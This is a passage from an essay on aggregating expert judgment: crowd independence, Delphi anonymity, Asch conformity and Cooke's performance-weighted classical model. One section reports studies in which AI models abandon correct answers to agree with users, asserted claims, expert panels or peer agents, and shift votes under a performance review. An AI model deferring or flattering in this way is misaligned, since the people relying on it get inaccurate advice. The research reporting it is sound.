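The second adviser is more accurate than before, but the average is much less accurate than before and no better than the second adviser's answer alone. For the average to be as accurate as it was when they answered independently, the correlation would have to stay below about 0.11, which is unlikely if the second adviser has taken the first one's answer seriously. The two answers are also less than half as far apart as before, so the principal will probably be more confident in the less accurate average. This is the same range reduction effect, with two people instead of twelve.

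Part of the problem is double counting. Suppose the second adviser forms an independent estimate and reports the midpoint between it and the first adviser's answer. The report has an error of 7.1, which is the best anyone can do with this information. If the principal doesn't know this and averages the report with the first adviser's answer, that answer gets three quarters of the weight, and the error rises to 7.9. She would do better to use the report alone. She could also correct the double counting if she knew the second adviser's original estimate, which is a good reason to have it written down.

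The same arithmetic applies when the principal shows her own estimate to a human expert or an AI before asking for theirs. Two advisers can also share errors without any contact, as two AI models trained on similar text may, and hiding the first answer doesn't prevent that.

### Answering one after another

On Estimize, forecasts arrived one at a time, so a mistake in an early forecast could influence many later ones. Da and Huang found that when more users had looked at the page before forecasting, an error in the early forecasts was more likely to persist into the final days before the announcement.

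Suppose people vote in turn on a yes-or-no question, each seeing the earlier votes, and each person's private hunch has a 70% chance of being right. If the first two votes agree, a sensible third person will follow them even against her own hunch, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the remaining votes add no new information. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both votes in a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. Seeing the earlier votes therefore helps a late voter, who is right about 84% of the time instead of 70%. But if 100 such people voted independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

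Real people follow others less mechanically, but Frey and van de Rijt's *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making* reports the same pattern in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between two answers to questions on subjects such as art, history and geometry, and some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, seeing the earlier votes made individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. Over eight sessions, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people voted independently and in 160 of 200 when they saw the earlier votes. Independent voting did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth.

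They then ran larger groups online. On easy questions, later voters corrected an early mistake if the sequence was long enough. On difficult ones, a wrong majority showed no tendency to correct itself. Seeing earlier votes helped groups of 100 on questions that most people got wrong on their own. Majorities were right on 30% of these questions when people saw earlier votes, compared with 9% when they voted independently. A few early correct votes can lead a group away from a common misconception. Groups of 15 showed no such benefit, and the experiments included few questions of this kind, so the finding is tentative.

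Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested influence on a much wider range of material. About 1,700 people gave some 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the ages of celebrities to the breeds of dogs. They saw either no one else's answers, the three most recent answers, three of the most confident answers, or the running consensus (the median so far, or the most popular choices). Only the running consensus made the crowd less accurate. On multiple-choice questions, the crowd was right 67% of the time with it and 72% without it. When the first three answers were poor, crowds that saw the consensus did not recover, while the others did.

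The effect on numerical questions was less clear. The crowd that saw the consensus did better than 63% of individuals, compared with 66% without it, but its average percentage error was slightly smaller (19% compared with 22%). This can happen if a crowd avoids a few very large errors. Whether seeing the consensus did harm on these questions therefore depends on whether one cares about typical performance or large errors.

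### Networks in which nobody dominates

In the studies described so far, influence mostly helped individuals and harmed the group or left it unchanged, but a group's average can also improve when people exchange estimates. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network or to a control group that saw no one else's answers. In the decentralised networks, everyone could see the answers of the same number of others, and the average estimate became more accurate. In the centralised networks, one person was connected to many more people than anyone else was, and the accuracy of the average depended on whether that person was right.

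Much as with Dalkey's holdouts and swingers, the improvement came because people with more accurate estimates moved less. But in a centralised network, the person in the middle may be the least accurate. In the cost example, suppose the other two can see only the estimate of the person who said 140. If they both move halfway toward 140, the average rises from 103 to 122, and the error becomes more than six times as large.

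A decentralised network doesn't guarantee a better average. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, groups in such networks converged on the average of their original estimates, so individuals became more accurate but the average did not improve. Accurate people may be harder to sway on some subjects than on others.

Da and Huang's results from Estimize show why a dominant member can be a problem. They ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, using Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The most influential users were no more accurate than anyone else. But when other users could see an influential user's forecast, they gave less weight to their own information, and the final consensus moved toward that forecast.

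Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that it isn't enough to know how centralised a group is. They treated a group's final answer as a mixture:

final answer = c × the influential person's first estimate + (1 − c) × the average of everyone's first estimates

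The value of c ranges from 0, where everybody counts equally, to 1, where one person decides. When first estimates are spread fairly evenly around the truth, a larger c makes the answer worse, because errors cancel less when one person's estimate gets more weight. But when a few people make enormous guesses, as in Zurich, the ordinary average is a poor estimate. A randomly chosen person is unlikely to be one of those few, so giving that person extra weight can bring the answer closer to the truth.

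Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups whose first estimates included a long tail of high guesses did better with more centralised influence, while other groups did better with less. However, their benchmark was the ordinary average. A principal who took the median instead would be protected from wild guesses without letting one adviser influence the rest, so centralisation would probably lose some of its advantage.

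### Discussion in small groups

In most of these experiments, people saw numbers or votes but couldn't ask for an explanation. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let participants talk. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

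The average of just four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 independent first estimates. Answering a second time can't explain the benefit by itself, because averages improved by less than 3% on the questions that people had not discussed. The groups also did more than average their numbers, since their answers were more accurate than those that any of seven simple rules would have produced from the members' first estimates. These rules included taking the median and giving more weight to confident members. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants mostly reported that they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

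This is strong evidence that discussion can add something to independent estimates, but the design kept a good deal of independence. Everyone wrote down an answer before talking, and each group talked without hearing the others. Estimates converged within groups, but the groups' averages moved further apart, so their errors could still cancel. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging revised estimates from people in different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging the same number from fewer groups.

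The result is also less helpful to a principal with one small panel. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten first estimates. The advantage appeared only with three or more groups. In the experiment by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, however, single groups of four improved a great deal by talking, perhaps because an online chat gave them more opportunity to work through the problem than one minute in a crowded auditorium.

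### When influence helps and when it harms

Mavrodiev and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad for crowds in general, because its effect depends on where people's estimates start. In their computer model of the Zurich experiment, people move partly toward the group's ordinary average and partly hold on to their original opinion. Because a few high guesses inflate that average, the typical estimate rises. The rise improves the typical estimate if it started well below the truth and worsens it if it started above. If it started only slightly below, it can rise past the truth.

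A person consulting advisers usually doesn't know the right answer, so she can't tell where their first estimates fall relative to it. But she can control several other conditions that affect the group's accuracy.

The most important factor is whether people answer privately before they see others' answers. Frey and van de Rijt point to earlier experiments in which groups did better when people could revise their votes after seeing others' independent votes. In their own experiments, groups became less accurate when people voted in sequence without first committing to an answer. In the work by Navajas and colleagues, the groups that gained from discussion had also begun with private answers. Once people have recorded private estimates, an early mistake can't shape all the others, and anyone who revises their estimate is responding to several separate judgments. This doesn't always lead to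 a better average, since the Zurich students also answered privately first and their average didn't improve.

Showing people a running consensus is risky because it combines many answers into one number that looks authoritative, even when most of those answers were influenced by earlier ones. Seeing other people's reasons can help if there is time to work with them, although the written reasons in the studies by Dalkey and by Bolger and colleagues made little difference. Influence is safer when it is spread evenly, or when the most influential people are also the most accurate. The research on Estimize suggests that a group can't be relied on to identify its most accurate members.

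A strong shared bias can weaken the case for independent answers, because averaging them doesn't remove it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Baccini and colleagues in which the effect depended on how strong the bias was, and small groups were more likely to reach the truth than large ones. It also cites 2019 research by Becker and colleagues in which people became more accurate and less polarised after influencing one another, even on questions where political bias might have misled them. So people who begin with a shared bias may still gain from hearing one another, and a principal who fears such a bias has a reason to arrange a discussion after collecting the private answers.

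Whether advisers should see one another's answers depends on how the principal will use them. If she will act on one adviser's final recommendation, she should let that adviser see everything relevant, including what others think. If she will average several answers or treat their agreement as a sign of reliability, she needs the answers advisers gave before seeing one another's. She can have both if she asks for private answers first and lets advisers revise them later, because an adviser who has heard what everyone else thinks can no longer give an independent estimate.

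## What anonymity protects and what it costs

Once advisers have written down their private answers, the organiser has to decide whether to attach names when sharing them. Anonymity makes disagreement safer, but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad answer.

An organiser can keep an expert's name from the other panellists, the facilitator or the people who read the result. The main methods differ in which of these groups learn the name.

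| | Other panellists | Facilitator | Readers of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Do not learn who gave which answer | Normally knows | See the group's answer, and sometimes a list of the panel's members |
| Nominal group technique | Know who proposed each idea, but not how anyone voted | Knows who proposed each idea, but cannot trace unsigned ballots | Usually see only the ideas and their points |
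| Structured expert judgment | Varies, since some panels meet and others answer in separate interviews | Knows, and scores each expert | Often see the experts' names and the separate answers, but not which belongs to whom |

Delphi panellists are anonymous to each other but not to the facilitator, who needs their names to show them their own earlier ratings and to ask outliers for their reasons.

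### Fear and deference

Suppose a junior engineer thinks her director's schedule is impossible. She may keep quiet in a meeting because the director decides on her promotion. If she does speak, her colleagues may give his date more weight than hers because he is the director, even if they have nothing to fear from him.

To remove the fear, the organiser has to hide the engineer's answer from anyone who could punish her for it. The organiser also has to hide which answer is the director's, even if he doesn't mind people knowing, so that the others don't defer to it. Delphi does both by circulating answers without names. This works less well in a small panel. If only one member is a geologist, everyone can guess who wrote the comment about rock.

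Psychologists use a related distinction, from Deutsch and Gerard (1955), between normative and informational influence. Normative influence comes from the group's power to reward and punish, while informational influence comes from other people's answers being evidence about the world. Anonymity can remove most of the normative influence, but it leaves most of the informational influence because people can still see what others think.

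### Asch's experiments

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The other members were working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. According to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, people went along with the group about 32% of the time, but 5.5% of the time when one other member gave the right answer.

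In one variant, the student heard the others' answers but wrote his own down privately. Students then followed the majority much less often. They had heard the same answers as before, so the drop must come from no longer having to disagree in public. They still followed the majority sometimes, which suggests that some students did doubt their own eyes.

Bond (2005) points out in *Group Size and Conformity* that Asch stressed informational influence, and thought most of the participants who yielded had decided the majority was right or might be. The textbook *Social Psychology* oversimplifies when it describes his participants as giving wrong answers in public without believing them.

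*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996), one of two large meta-analyses, pooled the results of 133 studies from 17 countries. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and tended to be higher in collectivist countries. But it included only groups whose members were physically together, so its results provide little evidence about the effects of hiding names.

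Bond's later analysis of 125 studies is more relevant because it found that the effect of a larger majority depended on whether people answered publicly or privately, and on whether they faced the majority or saw its answers on a control panel. This is probably because disagreeing with four people in front of them is more embarrassing than disagreeing with one. In one experiment Bond reviews, 203 women judged colours, and the size of the majority mattered most when they answered in public.

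Judging the length of lines is easy, so people had little reason to rely on others. Forecasting a war or the price of a new drug is hard, so a larger share of the influence probably comes from people treating others' answers as information. Dalkey's participants moved strongly toward the median even though nobody could see who had moved. Anonymity therefore doesn't replace the need to collect first answers before anyone has seen the others.

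### Sackman's attack on Delphi

The harshest early critique of Delphi came from RAND itself. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using the method until somebody had validated it. He complained of vague questions, hasty answers and consensus produced by suggestion. He also found considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's.

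Several of his charges concern anonymity. He called the usual arrangement "circular buck-passing". Suppose a ministry builds a port because a Delphi panel forecast heavy traffic, but the ships never come. The facilitator can say he only reported the panel's opinion, each panellist can blame the others, and the ministry can blame the experts.

Sackman also thought anonymity hid the panellists' interests. Experts on a technology usually want it to have a great future, and they tend to forecast that big developments will come early. He cites a study of multinational computer systems that admitted its 56 eminent panellists were probably biased in this way. A reader who doesn't know who sat on the panel can't allow for this bias.

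His third charge was that Delphi suppresses argument. In many studies only the outliers have to explain their answers, and they can avoid this by moving their answers to the middle, so a panellist can finish the exercise without justifying anything. Sackman wanted facilitators to prod the conformers and reward the outliers instead.

This last point seems right and is easy to act on. The charge about accountability is weaker than it sounds. Sackman's discussion of it cites no experiment in which named experts answered more carefully than anonymous ones, and an ordinary committee that issues a unanimous report also lets its members avoid individual responsibility. He wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven".

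Most of what he wanted is also compatible with keeping the panellists anonymous to one another. The facilitator can keep a file linking every answer to a name, let an auditor check it, and ask any expert for an explanation later. The published result can list the panel's members and their interests without revealing who said what. The facilitator can also ask everyone for reasons along with their first answers, so an unusual view brings no extra work.

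A traceable record weakens the protection if the wrong person holds it. If the junior engineer's director runs the panel, hiding her name from her colleagues does little to protect her. The principal may need an outside facilitator who keeps the names from the principal as well. How the experts are held accountable also matters. Checking forecasts against what happened gives experts a reason to be accurate, but a boss who checks them against his own opinion encourages the yes-men that Prendergast described.

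Sackman did not want to abolish anonymity. Even for informal exercises, he suggested varying its type and level and adding face-to-face argument where possible. The IDEA protocol now combines the two in a similar way.

### Do AI models answer differently when others can see their vote?

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI, which has no promotion to lose, still votes differently when others can see its vote. The researchers used a question with no right answer, such as whether a group should display bananas or apples in a room. They told each model which fruit it privately preferred and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other one. Then they told it either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote.

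Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the vote was public. Five did so more often when the prompt also said the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1's votes hardly changed when the ballot was public but changed strongly when the prompt added the review.

The models were role-playing, with an assigned preference and no room to explain their answers, so the result is not evidence that they fear anything. They may have continued the story with what a human employee would do. The cause hardly matters to a principal, because mentioning that the director will grade the answer may change it.

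### Changing only whose view it is

In the first section's example, the principal disguised her opinion by writing "a colleague suggests this supplier". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested something similar on seven small open models. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's belief in a wrong answer, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average.

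In some prompts, the user stated a belief directly, as in "I am a professor of computer science, and I believe…". Others attributed the same belief to someone else, as in "A professor of computer science… and they believe…". All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by an average of 13.6%. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts made almost no difference, at most 4.4% in any model. Attributing the belief to someone else therefore reduced its influence on the models, but it still influenced them a lot.

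Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the speaker. Six small open models answered a question, saw six lines that all asserted the same answer, and then answered again. Only the supposed source of the lines varied. When the models were only asked to double-check, they abandoned 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones.

| Source of the six lines | Right answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
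|---|---|---|
| No source, just "The answer is B" | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people ("Person 1") | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Most of the influence came from the bare assertion. Adding numbered people weakened it slightly, and only the expert panel clearly strengthened it. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect of expertise, perhaps because they varied how one user described himself rather than invoking a panel. In a separate test, Hu and Qu found that prefixing the lines with "An expert" also made hardly any difference.

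The table also shows that the models gave the professors extra weight whether they were right or wrong. The panel's prestige led the models to give up about 13 more right answers in every 100 when the panel was wrong, and to correct about 15 more wrong ones when it was right. Hiding expertise therefore loses useful information when the people behind a view are usually right. But where anyone can claim to be an expert, as in a chat window, it is safer to leave the claim out.

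Current models also follow the answers of unnamed people. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose the missing word in a sentence. They asked each question 100 times without any outside opinion and 100 times after reporting that other participants, who had no names or ranks, had all chosen a particular word.

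When ten participants backed a word that the model sometimes chose by itself, the model's use of it rose by 49 percentage points on average. The model's use of a word with a quite different meaning did not rise when they backed it. Several words often fit such a blank, so changing to another isn't necessarily a mistake. But a principal often asks for advice because two options look about equally good, and an anonymous opinion moved the models most in such cases.

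A speaker's group can matter too. Soffer and colleagues showed twelve open models a wrong answer that seven other participants all supported. Without group labels, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. On average, this rose to 16.7% when the others belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even a meaningless division into Group Blue and Group Green had this effect. People react in the same direction but more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the others belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% when they belonged to another.

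When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity without labels halved to 6.7%, and most of the labels' effect disappeared. Labels are still easy to leave out, and they add nothing to the argument.

### Debates between models without names

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model each answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Labels normally show each copy which answer is its own and which come from its peers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels.

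They describe an agent's belief in each answer as a number of points. The agent adds points for every answer it sees, then chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. Suppose it starts with 6 points for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and 1 for all other answers. If it adds one point for each of the two answers, it has a 7/12 (58%) chance of repeating its own and a 4/12 (33%) chance of switching to its peer's. If it instead adds five points for an answer labelled as a peer's, and still one for its own, the chance of switching rises to 8/16 (50%), even though it started out twice as confident in its own answer.

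All the agents were copies of one model, so when two disagreed, neither answer should have been better on average, and an unbiased agent should have chosen each about equally often. With labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to its peer's answer on 80% of disputed medical questions and kept its own on 19%. Without labels, it switched on 51% and kept its own on 49%. Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions, and in 18 of the 20 combinations the labels made agents more likely to choose the peer's answer.

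The accuracy results from the same Qwen test are better evidence than the even split, which a coin would also produce. Removing the labels cut the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but cut the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer by only 14.9%.

Removing the label is different from removing the agent's earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that hiding the earlier answer raised the rate at which one small model gave in to its peers from 8% to 89%. It also reports that in three of the four models tested, agents that had given in still represented their original reasoning in their internal activity, a parallel to Asch's public and private answers.

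Hiding the names of the models seems to matter much less. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 30 political statements, then revise their scores after seeing the others'. The models moved toward their peers whether or not they could see which model had given which score. Showing the names made only small differences, none of them statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the experiment found no effect. Dietrich does see a pattern in these differences, in which names increased conformity when all the scorers were the same model and reduced it when they were mixed. The models still knew which scores were their own, which Choi and colleagues had concealed.

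### Naming the adviser and hiding the asker

Human panels need anonymity mainly to protect the people who answer. An AI doesn't need this protection, so the principal has no reason to make its answer untraceable. She should record which model and version answered, the exact prompt, the date and the full reply. She can then rerun the question, check the advice against what happened and find out which model to stop trusting. An AI can't take the blame for a bad decision, so the record should also name the person who chose to rely on it. Without that name, consulting an AI adds to the lack of accountability that Sackman criticized in anonymous panels.

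When a principal consults an AI, she may need to hide her own identity. She can leave out her name and rank, avoid "I think", and say nothing about who will judge the answer. In a dispute, she can relabel the parties so that the AI can't tell which one she is. This withholds useful information if her experience bears on the question, but she can usually describe the experience without giving her title. "Two of our last five migrations lost data" gives an AI more information than "I have been head of IT for twenty years", and less reason to defer to her.

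These precautions hide who holds a view, but the view itself can still sway the AI. If the principal wants to know what the AI would have said without her influence, she has to leave out her opinion as well as her name.

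## Testing and weighting experts with questions whose answers are known

An expert who answers without knowing anyone else's view can still be badly wrong. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* gives results for 530 experts on 49 panels, who estimated quantities in fields such as volcanology, airport safety and food prices. Only 140 gave probabilities that fitted the true values well enough to pass a conventional statistical test. The best expert on a panel generally scored at least 10,000 times higher on that test than the worst.

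A principal who takes a plain average gives every expert the same influence. Structured expert judgment avoids this by testing the experts on seed questions, whose answers are known. The best-known version is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s and named after classical hypothesis testing.

### Ranges and seed questions

In the classical model, an expert answers each question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An engineer asked how many weeks it will take to move a firm's records might say 6, 10 and 20. She means there is a 5% chance the move will take six weeks or less, a 50% chance it will take ten or less, and a 5% chance it will take more than twenty. Her numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

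If the move takes 22 weeks, she may just have been unlucky. But if she answers 20 such questions, about one true value should fall in her lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say that seed questions must have answers the experts don't know and must make them weigh uncertainties rather than recall facts. The best seed questions concern the experts' own subject and have answers that will soon be published. For example, if the principal wants to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the organisers could ask about the shares in recent years, a month before the World Health Organization reports them. More often, organisers have to use existing results that the experts haven't seen, such as confidential reports.

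Hanea and Nane also want the seed questions to take the same form as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but they argue for at least 15.

### The calibration score

To score an expert, the organisers count how many true values fell in each of the four intervals and compare the counts with those expected:

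test statistic = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁ / 0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂ / 0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃ / 0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄ / 0.05)]

Here N is the number of seed questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values in the four intervals, and ln is the natural logarithm. An interval with no true values adds nothing to the statistic. With 20 questions and counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, the statistic is 0, and it grows as the counts move away from that pattern.

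The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Cooke computes it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for counts in four categories. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

A cautious expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 has a statistic of 2 × [8 ln(8/9) + 10 ln(10/9)], or 0.22, and a calibration score of 0.97. An overconfident expert has counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, so 12 of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have. The statistic is 2 × [12 ln 6 + 8 ln(4/9)], or 30, and the calibration score is about 0.0000014.

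Small differences in the score mean little, so it is useful for telling an expert who scores 0.4 from one who scores 0.0004, but not for ranking two good experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same 90% ranges on ten questions. One of them also had four medians exactly right, yet scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. The model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it, so the four exact answers skewed that expert's counts and lowered the score.

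### The information score and the combined weight

The test punishes ranges that are too wide much less than ranges that are too narrow. An expert whose 90% ranges caught all 20 true values, ten on each side of the median, would still score 0.24. To discourage people from giving vast, useless ranges, Cooke added an information score, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated:

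information score = 0.05 ln(0.05 / r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45 / r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45 / r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05 / r₄)

The organisers take the span that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this extended span that lie in the expert's four intervals. The organisers calculate the score for each question and average the results. If the extended span runs from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores about twice as much, at 1.15.

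An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, if the calibration score reaches the cut-off; otherwise 0

The table adds a third, precise expert, whose ranges are narrower than the cautious expert's and almost as well calibrated. For simplicity, each expert spaces the three quantiles the same way on every question.

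| | Cautious expert | Precise expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| Test statistic | 0.22 | 1.78 | 30.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.0000014 |
| Typical quantiles | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.0000025 |
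| Weight with a cut-off of 0.01 | 43% | 57% | 0% |

The overconfident expert has the highest information score, but it makes no difference because calibration scores on one panel can differ by a factor of millions, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of about three. The information score therefore matters mainly for choosing among experts who are already well calibrated.

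The theory includes a cut-off so that experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating the quantiles they really believe. It doesn't specify the cut-off's level, so the organisers usually find it by trial. They combine all the experts' estimates, score the combination on the seed questions as if it were one expert, drop the expert with the lowest calibration score and repeat. Then they keep the combination that scored best.

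The organisers combine the experts' answers by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions rather than of their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability between 0 and 11, so the principal can see that the experts disagree.

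### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit the seed questions will look good on those questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the same questions set the weights and tested them. To check whether the advantage held on new questions, they set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. A study with ten seed questions has 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45.

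Performance weights now scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the weights made no difference. Their average advantage in the combined score (calibration times information) was 44%, far smaller than on the original questions. In one study, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, their score was less than half that of equal weights. When Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33, performance weights scored higher in 42, with an average advantage of 63%.

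The advantage of performance weighting comes entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad. But performance weighting roughly doubled the information score in Colson and Cooke's data, so the ranges were about half as wide. A firm choosing between two suppliers may accept the lower calibration score to get a narrower range, while someone deciding how high to build a sea wall may prefer the wider one.

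The test may also favor narrow ranges, because an overconfident combination will often have no serious miss on only two or three held-back questions at a time. When Colson and Cooke held back half of the questions, performance weights won in 22 of the 33 studies and the average advantage fell to 28%. The advantage could have fallen because the larger test exposed more overconfidence, or because the weights were less reliable when set from only half the questions.

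Other researchers got mixed results with an earlier set of studies. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on that question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

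Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and he shows why with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is that tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. The objection is sound, and a longer record would not help in this example, because removing one toss shifts the forecast by the same amount however many tosses there were.

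In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) doubted that weighting experts unequally would bring much benefit, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. Cooke replied in the same issue, pointing to the public data on experts' performance, which they had not used.

Cooke and colleagues later tested whether high scores were due to luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, which should make little difference if no expert is consistently better than the others. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance could explain, so some experts are better than others across a set of seed questions. The test can't show that they are also better at the questions the principal cares about, which are often about a more distant future.

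A principal who wants only a single best estimate gains less from the weights. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as an equally weighted average of the experts' full distributions did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions. The comparison also used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which overstates the benefit of weighting.

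Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large favourable studies. But the data are public, and the results for new questions are consistent enough to justify testing experts when good seed questions exist. Excluding wildly overconfident experts probably helps more than fine-tuning the weights of the rest.

### Forecasting the ice sheets

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used the classical model to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea level under warming of 2°C and 5°C. Computer models of the ice sheets leave out or simplify important processes, and satellite records of them cover only about 25 years. So 22 specialists made the estimates in two workshops, near Washington and London.

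The specialists discussed the questions as a group before answering privately, so their first answers were not fully independent. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did. Besides the real questions, they answered 16 seed questions with known answers. In an earlier study of the same kind, one seed question was about how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10.

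Two participants had misunderstood definitions, which left 20 to score. Bamber and colleagues report calibration scores from 0.52 down to about 14 in a billion. The cut-off with the best combined score would have kept only two experts. To represent both workshops properly, the researchers chose a cut-off of 0.01, which kept eight. The same two experts still received 58% of the weight. On the seed questions, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.63 and was more informative than an equal weighting of all 20 experts, which had a calibration score of 0.13.

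The experts' combined estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100 with 2°C of warming and 51 cm with 5°C. The 95% quantiles were 81 cm and 178 cm. Other causes of sea-level rise could bring the total above two metres in the hotter case, and the researchers advised coastal planners to allow for this.

The exact weights of the eight experts hardly affected these results. Weighting all eight equally would have raised the median for 5°C by about 3 cm and the 95% quantile by about 9 cm. Choosing whom to leave out can matter much more. In an earlier trial with nine experts and 3°C of warming, equal weights gave an average rise of 62 cm by 2100, while performance weights, which relied on two of the nine, gave 34 cm. A planner would want to know that leaving out seven experts because of their answers to the seed questions had cut the forecast by almost half.

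Nobody will be able to check the 2100 forecasts for decades, so the seed questions are the main evidence about whose ranges to trust. This applies both to these specialists and to the AI models that researchers have since given the same task.

### Adding discussion: IDEA and the Sheffield framework

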